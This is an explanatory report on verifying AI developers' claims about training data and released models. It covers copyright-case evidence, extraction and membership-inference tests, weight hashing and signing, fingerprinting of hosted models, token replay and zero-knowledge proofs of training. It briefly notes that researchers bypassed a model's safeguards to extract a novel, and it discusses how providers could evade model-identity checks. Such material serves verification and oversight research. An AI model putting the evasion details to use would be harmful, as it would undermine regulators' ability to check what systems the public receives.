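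Alsup faulted Anthropic for keeping pirated books permanently, while the authors suing in New York object that OpenAI deleted its copies. ChatGPT Is Eating the World raised this apparent conflict when Wang ruled. A developer can largely avoid the conflict by deleting the text and keeping the catalogue, the hashes and a record of which models used the data.

In *Kadrey v. Meta*, internal messages showed that employees had worried about the legal risk of using LibGen, and that the company went ahead after the question reached its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta on fair use in June 2025, mainly because the authors had offered too little evidence that Meta's models harmed the market for their books. He did not rule on a separate claim that Meta had distributed pirated books. Meta had downloaded them with BitTorrent, a file-sharing system in which computers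 usually upload pieces of a file to others while downloading it. A manifest of the training data would not record such uploads, so that claim depends on network logs and engineers' memories.

The New York case has produced similar evidence. According to Arab News' *OpenAI, Microsoft executives' quotes on AI training threaten copyright defense*, a court filing unsealed in September 2026 quotes OpenAI's president replying "ah nice" on hearing that staff had found a way around the Times' paywall. Yeni Şafak's *Microsoft staff warned of 'astonishing theft' in OpenAI training* reported testimony by Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, that he would have had the model retrained if he had known about the unauthorised use of restricted material. The filing comes from the plaintiffs, who chose the quotations. Rijo's *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (2026)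 reported on 2 November that the publishers were asserting rights in 10.8 million works and that Stein had yet to rule on fair use.

Discovery usually reveals only what a plaintiff thinks to ask about. Concord and other music publishers sued Anthropic in 2023 over song lyrics and had access to its records, but they learned through the *Bartz* case that it had downloaded works from pirate libraries. In October 2025, a judge refused to let them add a claim about the downloads, partly because they hadn't investigated the matter sooner, and they filed a new lawsuit in January 2026.

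Getty Images sued Stability AI, the developer of the image generator Stable Diffusion, in Britain. During the trial in June 2025, Getty dropped its main claim about training because it couldn't show that any of the training had happened in the United Kingdom. Some of the generator's pictures included a version of Getty's watermark, which was good evidence that the training data contained Getty's photographs, but not of where the training took place. A cloud provider's records can usually show which country the chips were in.

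### Evidence from the model alone

Outsiders without access to records can try to get a model to reproduce its training data, a method called extraction. In *Extracting Books from Production Language Models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) gave four commercial models the opening of a book, repeatedly asked them to continue, and measured how much of the book the models reproduced in long, nearly word-for-word passages. For the first Harry Potter novel, they recovered about 77% from Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70% from Grok 3. Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced about 96% after the researchers bypassed its safeguards, and GPT-4.1 produced only 4% before it refused to continue.

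A model can't produce hundreds of consecutive words of a novel by chance, so a successful extraction is strong evidence that the training data contained the text. It doesn't show where the developer got the text, which for a famous novel could be a pirate library, a purchased copy, or thousands of quotations on fan sites. The source can affect liability, and in *Bartz* the developer agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle claims over books downloaded from pirate libraries.

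Failing to extract a book's text from a model is very weak evidence that the book wasn't in the training data. In the *Kadrey* case, prompts designed to bring out memorised text got no more than about 50 words from any of the plaintiffs' books, yet Meta's records showed that it had used them. Models memorise famous books much better than obscure ones because copies and quotations of famous books appear so often in the data, so most authors can't rely on extraction to show that their books were used.

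*Pop Quiz Attack* (2026) defines membership inference as testing whether a particular item was in the training data. The model doesn't have to reproduce anything for this test. Membership inference uses the same signal as the memorisation test for checkpoints, but an outsider usually has only the finished model, in which much of that signal has faded.

Researchers often measure these tests by how often they score a text from the training data higher than one from outside it. Guessing gives 50%. Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, tried several tests on the Pythia models and found that most did barely better than guessing. Large models are trained on most texts only once or a few times, and many texts outside the data closely resemble texts inside it. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) used a much stronger and more compute-intensive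 method that requires training many comparison models, and still scored below 70% under realistic conditions.

Some earlier results looked much better because of a flaw in the experiments, which compared texts from before a model's training cutoff with texts published afterwards. Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) showed that simple programs could beat the published tests on such collections without using the model, for example by looking for dates in the text. Newer benchmarks such as *OLMo-Detect* (2026) try to control for differences between the two sets of texts.

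A court would also need to know how often a test wrongly indicates that a developer trained on a work. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue that this usually can't be measured for a particular book, because doing so would require retraining the model without it. They suggest that owners add random text to what they publish, so that they can test for it later. Suppose a newspaper generates 1,000 random strings, publishes one and keeps the other 999 secret. A later model that had not trained on the published string would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of assigning it a higher probability than all the others. This test is sound, but it helps only owners who prepared before the training, and a developer may remove the string when cleaning its data. The newspaper would also need the model's exact probabilities, which a court could order the developer to provide.

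### What courts can use and most regulators can't

The plaintiffs in these cases had strong reasons to search. The News Plaintiffs sent experts across the country for days at a time because each article they found could increase their damages. A regulator with a small staff and dozens of developers to supervise has much less reason to spend 27 person-days on one company's data. But plaintiffs look only for what they can sue over, so a newspaper has no motive to find out whether a developer understated its training compute. A settlement also usually ends the search, as it did in *Bartz*.

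Courts can also question witnesses under oath, which helps when a record is ambiguous or missing. Lawyers can compare a witness's answers with internal messages and testimony from other cases. In May 2026, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce testimony from its separate trial against Elon Musk because the testimony might reveal inconsistencies, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Produce Testimony From Musk Case in Copyright Suits* (2026). By contrast, the European Commission sends its requests for information to companies, whose lawyers can write the replies.

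A company that expects a lawsuit must stop deleting relevant records. Under Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 37(e), a judge can act if a party loses irreplaceable electronic evidence because it didn't take reasonable steps to keep it. If the loss harms the other side, the judge can order whatever is needed to repair the harm. If the party meant to deprive the other side of the evidence, the judge can tell the jury to presume the evidence was unfavourable to that party, or even decide the case against it. The News Plaintiffs have asked Stein's court to treat the missing ChatGPT logs in this way.

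This gives a developer a good reason to keep its records, but often only after it has made the important decisions about data. OpenAI, for example, deleted Books1 and Books2 about a year before the authors sued. A law can require developers to keep manifests, hashes and job logs from the first day of training, so a regulator doesn't have to wait for a dispute.

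## How can a filing be tied to the exact model released?

A developer can tie a filing to one exact set of weights by including a hash of the weight files. Anyone can check the hash if the developer publishes the weights. If the developer keeps them on its own servers, outsiders can test only the model's answers, and those tests can catch a crude substitution but often miss a subtle one.

A product name identifies a model less reliably than a hash of its weights, because a developer can fine-tune the model again, compress it to save money, or send some users' questions to a smaller version, all under the same name. Bruckner (2026), in *One Token Is Enough*, had to sort out model names before comparing models on OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many companies' models. Its catalogue listed some weights several times, for example under a dated name and as a free version.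 Names ending in "-latest" switched to new weights as the developer updated the model. A regulator that receives test results in March can't tell from the name whether the public is still using the same weights in June.

### One hash for many files

The weights of a large model fill many files. To cover them all with one hash, the developer's program can combine the files' hashes in pairs until only one is left, called the Merkle root. For four files:

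h₁ = H(file 1), h₂ = H(file 2), h₃ = H(file 3), h₄ = H(file 4)

h₁₂ = H(h₁, h₂), h₃₄ = H(h₃, h₄)

root = H(h₁₂, h₃₄)

If someone changes one weight in file 3, h₃, h₃₄ and the root all change. A verifier who has the root and file 3 can check that the file belongs to the model, without the other three files, by hashing it and combining the result with h₄ and then h₁₂. With 1,024 files, the verifier would need only ten extra hashes.

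The developer would put the root hash in its filing, sign the filing, and enter the hash in a public log on the day of release. If the developer gave investigators the file of a different, better-behaved model a year later, they would notice because its hash would not match the one in the log. The log would also show how often the developer changes its weights, which some companies may regard as confidential.

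Software for signing models already exists. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a format that Google, Nvidia and the security company HiddenLayer helped develop through the Open Source Security Foundation. The signing program writes a manifest that pairs each file's path with its hash, signs the manifest, and stores the signature in a separate file. The manifest can cover the weights, datasets, configuration files and the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. Because the manifest is a plain list rather than a Merkle tree, a verifier needs the whole list to check one file, though the files are equally well protected.

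A developer can sign with an ordinary private key or use Sigstore, a service that links the signature to an online account and records it in a public log. To check a model, a user runs one command with its files, the signature and the expected signer's identity. According to OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025), two large sites for sharing models, Nvidia's NGC and Google's Kaggle, have adopted the format.

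The signature doesn't show whether the weights came from the declared training run. Maruseac and colleagues planned to add fields for the training data and hardware, but those entries would still be the signer's own statements.

### Changes after the evaluation

A hash doesn't show whether a change to a model is trivial or important. The invented model's 250 billion weights take up 500 gigabytes at 16 bits each. To serve the model more cheaply, the developer might quantise it, which means storing each weight with fewer digits. At 4 bits per weight, the model takes up 125 gigabytes and may behave almost as before, but the root is completely different. The root also changes if the developer only saves the same weights in five files instead of four. Fine-tuning the model to stop refusing dangerous requests changes the root too, and the new root looks no more different from the original than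 in the other two cases.

A filing therefore needs a recorded chain from the weights that evaluators tested to the weights that the public uses. For the invented model, with shortened hashes, the chain might look like this:

| Step | Weights before | Weights after | What the developer records | How a verifier can check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | 7c1e | 7c1e | Tests, results and dates | Hash the files that the evaluators used |
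| Fine-tuning | 7c1e | 90ab | Data, code and settings | Retrain part or all of the step |
| Quantisation | 90ab | e45d | Conversion program and settings | Repeat the conversion and compare hashes |
| Release | e45d | e45d | Product name, dates and share of users | Compare with the weights on the servers |

Repeating the quantisation takes very little computing compared with training. If the conversion program gives the same output every time, the verifier will get the same hash as the developer.

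The chain doesn't show that the evaluators' results still hold for e45d. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) warn in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* that quantisation or fine-tuning can unintentionally affect a model's safety. But the regulator can see from the chain that the developer changed the weights twice after the tests, and can ask for some of the tests to be repeated.

### What the EU treats as one model

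Under EU law, all three sets of weights probably count as the same model. The European Commission considers that a model's lifecycle begins at the start of the large pre-training run that builds its general abilities. Anything the provider later develops from that run, before or after release, is part of the same model. The Commission chose this broad definition because developers constantly quantise, merge and distil models, which makes it hard to say where one model ends and the next begins.

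| Weights | Position under the guidelines |
|---|---|
| The provider's weights after the main run | The original model |
| The provider's fine-tuned version | Same model, same documentation |
| The provider's 4-bit version | Same model, same documentation |
| Weights from the provider's next large pre-training run | New model, new documentation |
| Another company's version, modified with 1% of the original compute | Normally no new provider, so no separate documentation |
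| Another company's version, modified with 40% of the original compute | Normally a new provider, which documents only its modification |

Distillation is harder to classify. If a provider trains a small model from random weights to imitate its large one, the small model could count as a development of the large model or as a new model with its own pre-training run. The guidelines mention distillation as a source of difficulty but don't settle this case.

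The provider has to keep its technical documentation up to date throughout the model's lifecycle. The guidelines' section on the lifecycle sets no deadline for updates and doesn't define how large a change has to be to require one. The safest reading is that the provider should update the documentation with each new set of weights it releases. A provider might object that a 4-bit copy changes nothing worth reporting. A list of hashes would be an easy compromise, because the provider could add a line for each release and rewrite the descriptions only when something important changed.

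The one-third rule for companies that modify someone else's model leaves a larger gap. The European Commission acknowledges that few modifications may currently use enough compute to meet the threshold. A hosting company that quantises a published model does almost no training, so it normally doesn't become a provider and doesn't have to file anything. Its customers could be using weights whose hash isn't in any company's documentation.

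It is less clear who modified the model when a customer fine-tunes it through the developer's own interface. The customer supplies the data, but the new weights usually stay on the developer's servers. The Commission would decide case by case, and control over the weights may be an important factor. If the developer counts as the modifier, what the law treats as one model could include thousands of customers' versions.

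### Do regulators ask for a hash?

The EU comes closest to asking for a hash in its voluntary Code of Practice, which providers can use to demonstrate that they comply with the AI Act. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Oliver and Bommasani, 2025) introduces the transparency chapter, in which signatories commit to three measures. The chapter comes with a form for the technical documentation.

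The European Commission's *Model Documentation Form* has a "Model authenticity" field for evidence of the model's provenance and authenticity "where available". Its two examples are a secure hash if the provider distributes the model's files and a web address if it offers the model as a service. The AI Office can use a web address to find the service, but not to identify the weights behind it. The provider of a hosted model could also give a hash, but the form doesn't prompt it to.

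The AI Office and national authorities can see this field only if the AI Office requests it. Companies that build products on the model don't receive it, although they have good reason to check that they are using the documented version. The form also asks for the names of the public versions it covers, the models the provider built on, and the date of the last update. Adding a hash next to each version name would take the provider minutes and make the form much more useful as evidence.

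American state laws also raise the question of what a filing covers. California's SB 53, for example, requires a report when a developer releases a new model, so a regulator has to know which weights the report covers and when later weights count as a new model.

### Testing a hosted model by its answers

A verifier can check published weights by downloading the files, hashing them and comparing the result with the filing. For a hosted model, the verifier would need access to the developer's servers. Even then, hashing a file shows only that the developer has it, not that it is the model answering the public's questions.

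Some tests need only the model's answers. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, collect two sets of answers to the same prompts, one from weights they trust and one from the interface they want to check. They then count the positions at which tokens match in pairs of answers to the same prompt. If both sets come from the same model, answers from different sets should match about as often as answers within a set. If they match clearly less often, the models probably differ.

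The researchers used 25 prompts, with an average of ten answers per prompt and at most 50 tokens per answer. They set the test to raise a false alarm 5% of the time. The test had a median 77.4% chance of detecting a model that they had quantised or watermarked (altered so that its text carries a hidden mark). It was much worse at telling 16-bit weights from the full-precision originals. In the summer of 2024 they audited 31 commercial interfaces for Meta's Llama models, at a cost of less than a dollar each, and found that 11 gave answers that differed from those of Meta's published weights.

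Cai and colleagues got worse results. They trained programs to distinguish the text of four models from the text of their 8-bit copies, and the programs were right about half the time, no better than guessing. When they tried the test of Gao and colleagues on quantised versions of smaller models, it detected the change less than 20% of the time. This is hard to reconcile with the earlier study, in which the test did well against 8-bit copies. A regulator should therefore measure the test's accuracy on the model in question before relying on the test. Cai and colleagues conclude that no software test reliably catches a provider determined to evade it.

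Bruckner uses much shorter answers. He gave 165 models tasks such as naming a random number between 1 and 100, flipping a coin or picking a colour, in four languages, and usually repeated each question 30 times. The survey cost $34.44. Models are bad at choosing randomly, and each has its own biases. Asked in English for a number, Qwen3-Max gave 42 every time, while Claude Sonnet 5 favoured 47.

Bruckner's test had an equal error rate of 7.3% with all 40 combinations of question and language, meaning that at one setting it wrongly rejected 7.3% of true claims about a model's identity and wrongly accepted the same share of false ones. But he tested the true claims by comparing two halves of the same set of answers. When the reference answers came from a different hosting company, as they usually would for a regulator, the chance that a true match scored better than a false one fell from 97%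 to 88%.

In 10 of the 34 pairs of hosts offering the same model, the two hosts' answers were further apart than those of the closest 5% of pairs of different models. A typical pair of different models is much further apart than the closest 5%, so Bruckner overstates the result when he says these hosts differed more than two distinct models typically do. He also notes possible innocent explanations, such as updated weights or permitted quantisation. In another case, a model that one company markets as its own was statistically indistinguishable from an open-weight Qwen model. That would justify asking the company what it wrote in the form's field for earlier models, though it doesn't prove that the weights are the same.

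Unofficial resellers seem to be a bigger problem. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) describes an audit of 24 third-party interfaces that offer well-known models more cheaply or in countries where the developer doesn't offer them. Eleven failed a fingerprint test, and three more differed substantially from the official models.

All these tests need a trusted source of reference answers. For a closed model that source is normally the developer's own interface, so the tests can expose a dishonest reseller but not a dishonest developer. Gao and colleagues also suggest comparing an interface's answers with its earlier ones to see whether the model has changed. A regulator could use this approach by collecting answers from the weights the evaluators tested, then asking the same questions through the public interface every month. If the answers changed, it could check whether the developer had recorded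 new weights. Bruckner's method would not work for every model, because he had to exclude those that always reason privately before answering, including OpenAI's o-series.

### Replaying answers with the weights

A verifier with access to the weights can run a much stricter test. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) replays a model's answer token by token, using the original random seed. At each step, the model gives every possible next token a score, and the software adds a random number to each score and picks the token with the highest total. With the same weights and seed, the verifier should nearly always get the same token.

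Small rounding differences between chips sometimes change which token has the highest total, so the verifier measures the gap between the highest total and the total for the token in the host's answer. Suppose the verifier's totals are 7.42 for "river", 7.40 for "lake" and 3.10 for "piano". If the host's answer contains "lake", the gap is 0.02, which rounding could easily cause, but if it contains "piano", the gap is 4.32, which is too large to come from rounding. The verifier averages the gaps over hundreds or thousands of tokens.

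When the host was honest, over 98% of the tokens matched exactly. The method distinguished a 4-bit copy from the original almost perfectly within 300 tokens. Subtler changes, such as storing the model's working memory less precisely, typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. If the host also records compressed samples of the model's internal calculations, two tokens are enough to detect the 4-bit copy.

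Karvonen and colleagues tested models with up to about 30 billion weights. On the largest, differences between the host's and the verifier's chips could hide very small changes. They didn't test speculative decoding, a common speedup in which a small model drafts text and the large one checks it. The host also has to disclose how its software picks tokens and share the seeds with the verifier.

The method requires the weights, so outsiders can't use it on closed models. A regulator could arrange for a replay inside the developer's building, much as courts have done for training data. Its inspectors would first hash the weights and compare the result with the filing. They would then replay answers the regulator had obtained as an ordinary customer. The developer would have to supply the seeds, any hidden instructions added to the questions, and any private reasoning that came before the answers.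 This would connect the filing to what the public receives, at least for the sampled answers.

A replay can also reveal faults in the serving software, which a hash of the weights would not detect. Karvonen and colleagues cite a bug at Anthropic that for weeks kept its software from picking the most likely tokens. As a result, some answers to English questions contained Thai or Chinese characters.

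Special hardware could check the weights continuously. A trusted execution environment is a sealed part of a chip that can sign a statement of which program and weights it has loaded. Cai and colleagues ran a small Llama model on an Nvidia H100 with and without this protection. With 64 requests at once, the protection reduced the number of tokens per second by less than 3%, although the first token of each answer took 16% longer to arrive. The verifier has to trust the chip maker instead of the developer, and the developer has to agree to use the hardware. The verifier also needs a registered hash to compare with the chip's statement, but the EU's form accepts a web address instead of a hash for a hosted model.

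## Can records be checked without exposing trade secrets?

A regulator can check training records without making them public, because the law can bind its staff to secrecy. Records that the developer won't show even to the regulator are harder to check. Revealing one entry in a record while keeping the rest hidden takes little computation, but cryptographic proofs that cover the training itself have worked only for models thousands of times smaller than the largest commercial ones.

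### Secrecy duties and redaction

Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires the Commission, national authorities and anyone else who helps apply the Act to protect the trade secrets they obtain, including source code. They can request only data strictly necessary for their task, and must protect it against cyberattack and delete it once they no longer need it. The duty to protect trade secrets has exceptions, taken from the EU's Trade Secrets Directive, for cases such as revealing wrongdoing in the public interest.

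Because of these duties of secrecy, the Commission can demand extensive information and access. It must state the legal basis and purpose of an Article 91 request for information, but a provider can't refuse just because the answer contains trade secrets. If the answer isn't enough to assess compliance, Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model. The Commission can appoint independent experts, who have the same duty of secrecy, and request access through the provider's interface or other technical means, including source code.

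Suppose the Commission examines a data manifest in 2027, closes the matter and deletes its copy under the deletion rule. If a whistleblower reports a missing dataset in 2029, the Commission can ask for the manifest again, but it can't tell whether the developer has edited it since 2027. The Commission could avoid this problem by keeping the manifest's hash, which reveals almost nothing about the contents.

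American state laws mostly require developers to publish documents, so they protect secrets through redaction. Under California's SB 53, a developer can remove whatever is necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe the kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the secret, and keep the full text for five years. New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, let the attorney general see a developer's safety protocol with only the redactions that federal law required. Later amendments brought the act closer to SB 53.

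AB 2013, California's law on training data, has no redaction clause, so xAI's lawsuit against it is the main test so far of how much training information a developer can withhold as a trade secret.

### xAI's challenge to AB 2013

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued California on 29 December 2025, three days before the law took effect. The next day it published a short summary that, it said, revealed no trade secrets. In xAI's *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), the company asked a federal court to stop the state from enforcing the law against it while the case continued.

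xAI claims that the sources and sizes of its datasets, and its methods of cleaning them, are trade secrets. It argues that models differ largely because their data differ. If a developer trained a legal model on court documents from a source its rivals had overlooked, naming the source would let them collect the same documents. Rivals could also learn from the sizes where their own data was thin, and from the cleaning methods what xAI had found to work. xAI says that it gives employees access only to the datasets they need, and only for a limited time. It argues that California, by forcing publication without compensation, takes its property in breach of the Constitution. It also objects that the law compels it to speak and is too vague.

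xAI believes that consumers want to know how well a model performs, not what went into it, so only competitors would benefit from the disclosures. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026), a nonprofit that filed a brief with 28 scholars and civil society groups, compare the summary to an ingredient label. They point out that developers don't have to hand over datasets, algorithms or source code. Parents may want to know whether a developer trained a chatbot on datasets known to contain child abuse images, and a company buying an AI system may want to know whether the data could expose it to lawsuits. Performance tests answer neither question. Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) summarises another supporting brief, which argues that people need this information as citizens as well as consumers, because a few large companies control what the public can learn about these systems.

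On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to grant xAI an injunction against California's AI training data law. According to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026), he accepted that datasets could in principle be trade secrets. But xAI hadn't claimed that its own datasets were unique or unusually large, or that its cleaning methods were distinctive, and it had conceded that many companies' datasets overlap. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes his criticism of the company's "generalizations and hypotheticals".

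xAI did better on free speech. Bernal treated the summaries as probable commercial speech, which the Constitution protects less strongly than political speech. Even so, MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026) quotes his conclusion that xAI had shown a "distinct possibility" of winning. An injunction requires a likelihood.

xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* (Atkins, 2026) reported that the judges appeared sceptical of the company's case at a hearing on 18 November and cited recent decisions upholding disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change. One judge also asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI,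 2026). The court had not published a decision by 28 November, and developers still have to comply with the law. The appeal concerns only the temporary injunction, so a ruling for California wouldn't settle the constitutional questions.

If xAI wins, the court's reasons will affect which disclosures states can still require. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports fears that a broad free-speech ruling could undermine SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. A ruling on trade secrets would probably threaten fewer laws, and it wouldn't necessarily stop a state from requiring the same facts in a confidential filing, because the harm xAI describes comes from rivals reading them.

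xAI's argument is much stronger for an exact list of sources than for a general summary with size ranges. A law could require the summary in public and the exact list in confidence. If the developer published a hash of the list alongside the summary, it couldn't later give the regulator a different list.

### Full access under a duty of secrecy

The retraining and memorisation tests described earlier need the data, code, settings and checkpoints. Choi and colleagues assume that the developer can trust the verifier to keep all of this secure, and they leave confidentiality to future work.

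A verifier with full access can follow up on anything that looks odd, which none of the more private methods allows. If a folder has a strange name, for example, the verifier can open it, read some of the text and ask the supposed supplier whether it sold the data.

The developer has to trust the verifier's staff, contractors and computers. The invented model's 500 gigabytes of weights would fit on a portable drive, and a thief who copied them from a regulator's server would have the whole model. Inspecting the records at the developer's building, an approach American courts have used under protective orders, reduces this risk, but the verifier then has to trust the developer's machines. Wherever the inspection takes place, the verifier also has to trust that the developer has produced all the relevant files.

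### Opening one entry of a record

A regulator often needs only one fact from a training record. For the hypothetical run on 8,000 chips, it might want the chip-hours to compare with the cloud provider's invoice, while the developer wants to keep its data sources and cleaning methods secret. The Merkle tree, described earlier for hashing a model's files, lets the developer reveal the chip-hours entry without revealing the others.

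Suppose the record has eight entries, and the chip-hours are the fifth. The developer adds a long random number, r, to each entry and hashes the two together. It builds the tree from these hashes and puts the root in a signed and timestamped filing. To open entry 5, the developer sends the regulator the entry, its random number and three hashes: h₆, h₇₈ and h₁₂₃₄. With invented and shortened hashes, the regulator calculates:

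h₅ = H("chip-hours: 5,760,000", r₅) = 3fa1

h₅₆ = H(h₅, h₆) = H(3fa1, 88c0) = d27e

h₅₆₇₈ = H(h₅₆, h₇₈) = H(d27e, 1b94) = 60f3

root = H(h₁₂₃₄, h₅₆₇₈) = H(a5d8, 60f3) = c419

If the root in the filing is c419, the developer hasn't changed the entry since it filed. The regulator learns nothing about the other seven entries except the three hashes.

The random numbers protect entries that are easy to guess. Utilisation, for example, is probably a whole percentage between 20 and 60. Without r₆, anyone who received h₆ could hash all 41 possibilities and see which matched. A rival could likewise hash a public dataset to find out whether the developer had used it.

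The verifier should choose which entries to open, and only after the developer has filed the root. Suppose a record lists 1,000 datasets and describes 20 of them falsely. A verifier that opens 100 entries at random and compares each with the data itself has about an 88% chance of finding at least one false description. If the developer chose the 100 entries, it would avoid the false ones.

A developer can also use a Merkle tree to show that a particular file isn't on a list. The developer sorts the list by the files' hashes before building the tree. To show that a file whose hash begins 5b isn't there, it shows that two entries, with hashes beginning 5a and 5c, are next to each other in the list. This rules out only exact copies of the file, and it reveals the two neighbours' hashes.

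The same structure could make redactions under SB 53 more trustworthy. A developer could publish a hash in place of each passage it removed. If a court ordered the developer to produce a passage four years later, the court could use the hash to check that the developer hadn't rewritten it. In each of these uses, a verifier without other evidence, such as the invoice, still has to trust that the entry was true when the developer wrote it.

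### Testing on a cluster that both sides trust

A verifier can run the full tests without taking the data away if both sides trust the computers. Shavit's proposal for checking large training runs relies on a cluster that both sides trust. The developer brings its encrypted transcript, and the verifier brings its testing program. Both sides inspect the hardware and the program, disconnect the cluster from all networks, and check that the files match the hashes in the developer's filing. The program then retrains the chosen segments and reports whether the results match the transcript. Afterwards, the two sides erase the disks.

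The cluster can be fairly small. Retraining 1% of the invented run would take 80 chips for 30 days, as calculated earlier. But the chips would have to be the right kind, and each side would need engineers who could find a hidden recording device or a flaw in the program.

This arrangement can also protect the verifier's secrets. A regulator might want to search the data for dangerous biological methods without giving the developer the list of texts it is searching for. Similarly, an author could have an unpublished novel compared with the data without revealing it to the developer.

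The two sides also need to limit the questions, because twenty well-chosen yes-or-no questions are enough to identify one item in a list of a million. They could agree on the tests in advance and have the program report only whether each segment passed or failed, although a failure reported without details would give the verifier little to investigate.

Secure hardware could replace the shared building. The developer would run the testing program on its own premises, inside a trusted execution environment (the sealed part of a chip described earlier), and the chip would sign the result. The verifier would then have to trust the chip's design and the secrecy of its signing key. Researchers with physical access to the machines have repeatedly broken such protections, and a developer has unlimited access to its own. When the stakes are high, a guarded cluster therefore seems safer than a sealed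 chip alone.

### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In a proof of training, the statement is that a particular learning method, run on a particular dataset, produced a particular model. The verifier sees only commitments to the data and the weights. A commitment fixes a value while hiding it, for example by hashing the value together with a random number. A developer that cannot break the underlying cryptography has only a negligible chance of producing a proof that passes for a false statement.

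The verifier doesn't have to repeat the calculation, because a random test can show whether the result is right. Most of the work in training a model is multiplying tables of numbers, called matrices. Suppose a developer claims that multiplying A by B gives C:

A = [1 2; 3 4], B = [5 6; 7 8], C = [19 22; 43 50]

The verifier picks a random pair of numbers, r = (1, 2), and compares two much shorter calculations:

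A · (B · r) = A · (17, 23) = (63, 143)

C · r = (63, 143)

The two results agree. If the developer had written 51 instead of 50 in C, the second result would be (63, 145). For tables with 10,000 rows and columns, the full multiplication takes about a trillion steps, while the check takes about 300 million. An unlucky choice of r can let a false table pass, but this almost never happens if the verifier picks from a very large range of numbers. Proof systems use a more elaborate version of this check, in which the verifier never sees the tables.

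The verifier has little work to do, but the developer has a great deal, because it has to express every step of the training as equations and prove that they hold. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compares its own system with four earlier ones. Garg and colleagues published the first practical proofs of training in 2023, for logistic regression, a simple statistical method. In 2024, Abbaszadeh and colleagues published Kaizen, which handles neural networks. ZKAudit and Confidential-DPproof also date from 2024, and Confidential-DPproof also proves that the training met a privacy standard.

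| System | Model | Weights | Time to produce the proof | Size of the proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garg and colleagues | Logistic regression | 1,000 | 10 minutes, after an hour of preparing commitments | 350 MB |
| Kaizen | Image model | 10.1 million | 15 minutes per update | 1.63 MB |
| ZKAudit | Image model | 3.5 million | 5.5 minutes per update | 9 kB |
| Confidential-DPproof | Logistic regression | 41,000 | 100 hours, with the verifier online throughout | None to pass on |
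| Liang and colleagues | Four language models | 1.1 to 1.5 billion | 41 to 59 seconds for one test of the finished model | 17 to 20 MiB |

Training OPEN-1B, the replayable language model described earlier, took 80,957 updates. At Kaizen's speed, proving that many updates one after another would take more than two years, even for a model with only 10 million weights.

The fastest result is in *zkDL* (2023), which reports less than a second per update for an eight-layer network that also has 10 million weights, with 64 examples in each batch. Kaizen's image model probably needs much more arithmetic per weight, which would explain part of the gap. If each example takes six operations per weight, as in the 6 · P · D formula, one of these updates is about 3.8 × 10^9 FLOP. At one update per second, a proof for the invented run of 8.25 × 10^24 FLOP would take about 68 million years, or about 8,500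 years if the work were split perfectly across 8,000 copies of the proving machine. This is a crude extrapolation, but even if proving were a thousand times faster, it would still take far longer than the training.

Liang and colleagues avoid the problem by instead proving that a committed model gets a certain score on texts that an auditor chooses. The auditor first decides how to calculate the score. The developer then commits to the weights before the auditor reveals the texts, so the developer can't adjust the model to suit them. Because the proof covers a single use of the finished model, the computation it requires doesn't depend on the length of the training.

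The figure of 41 to 59 seconds is for a passage of 512 tokens. For a model with 13 billion weights, the figure was 131 seconds. A novel of 120,000 tokens would need about 234 such passages, or 8.5 hours on that model. Preparing the commitment takes 124 to 142 seconds per billion weights, so a model with 250 billion weights might need nine or ten hours, but only once. That would be practical for a large developer. However, the proving times were calculated by timing each kind of operation separately on artificial numbers and adding the results, not by timing a complete proof for a real model.

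A score can be evidence about training because it can reveal memorisation. A newspaper that had published one of 1,000 random strings, as in the earlier example, could obtain proven scores for all of them without seeing the weights. The test might also help check a claim that a developer trained a model on a specialist subject. Liang and colleagues cite earlier work where further training on biomedical texts reduced a model's error on such texts from 1.32 to 0.99. But a different biomedical dataset might have had the same effect. Liang and colleagues warn against treating their certificate as a guarantee of a model's provenance.

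The proof applies to a copy of the weights that the developer has converted to whole numbers to simplify the equations, so a regulator would need a way to connect that copy to the hash of the released files. The regulator would also have to trust the program that turns the model into equations, because an error there could make a valid proof meaningless.

### False labels and undeclared data

No cryptographic method can show that a developer described its data truthfully. Suppose a manifest labels a dataset "licensed from publisher X" when the developer downloaded it from a pirate library. A Merkle proof can show that the manifest contains this label, and a proof of training can show that the model learned from those exact files, but both proofs would be valid even though the label is false. A court may need to know the true source, as in *Bartz*.

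The publisher could help by signing the dataset's hash when it delivers the files. The verifier would then have the publisher's word as well as the developer's, which is an improvement if the two have no reason to collude. Without a signature, somebody has to read the contract or call the publisher. That is easiest with full access, so false labels are hardest to catch with the methods that best protect the developer's secrets.

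Checking the entries in a list of twelve declared datasets can't reveal an undeclared thirteenth. A complete proof of training could, because training on the twelve alone wouldn't produce the same weights. The proof would have to cover every update from the random starting weights, because an existing model used as the starting point might already have learned from the thirteenth dataset. A developer could also train one model on pirated novels, have it write new text, and truthfully declare that text as synthetic data for the next model. The proof for the second model would be correct, but the novels would appear only in the first model's records.

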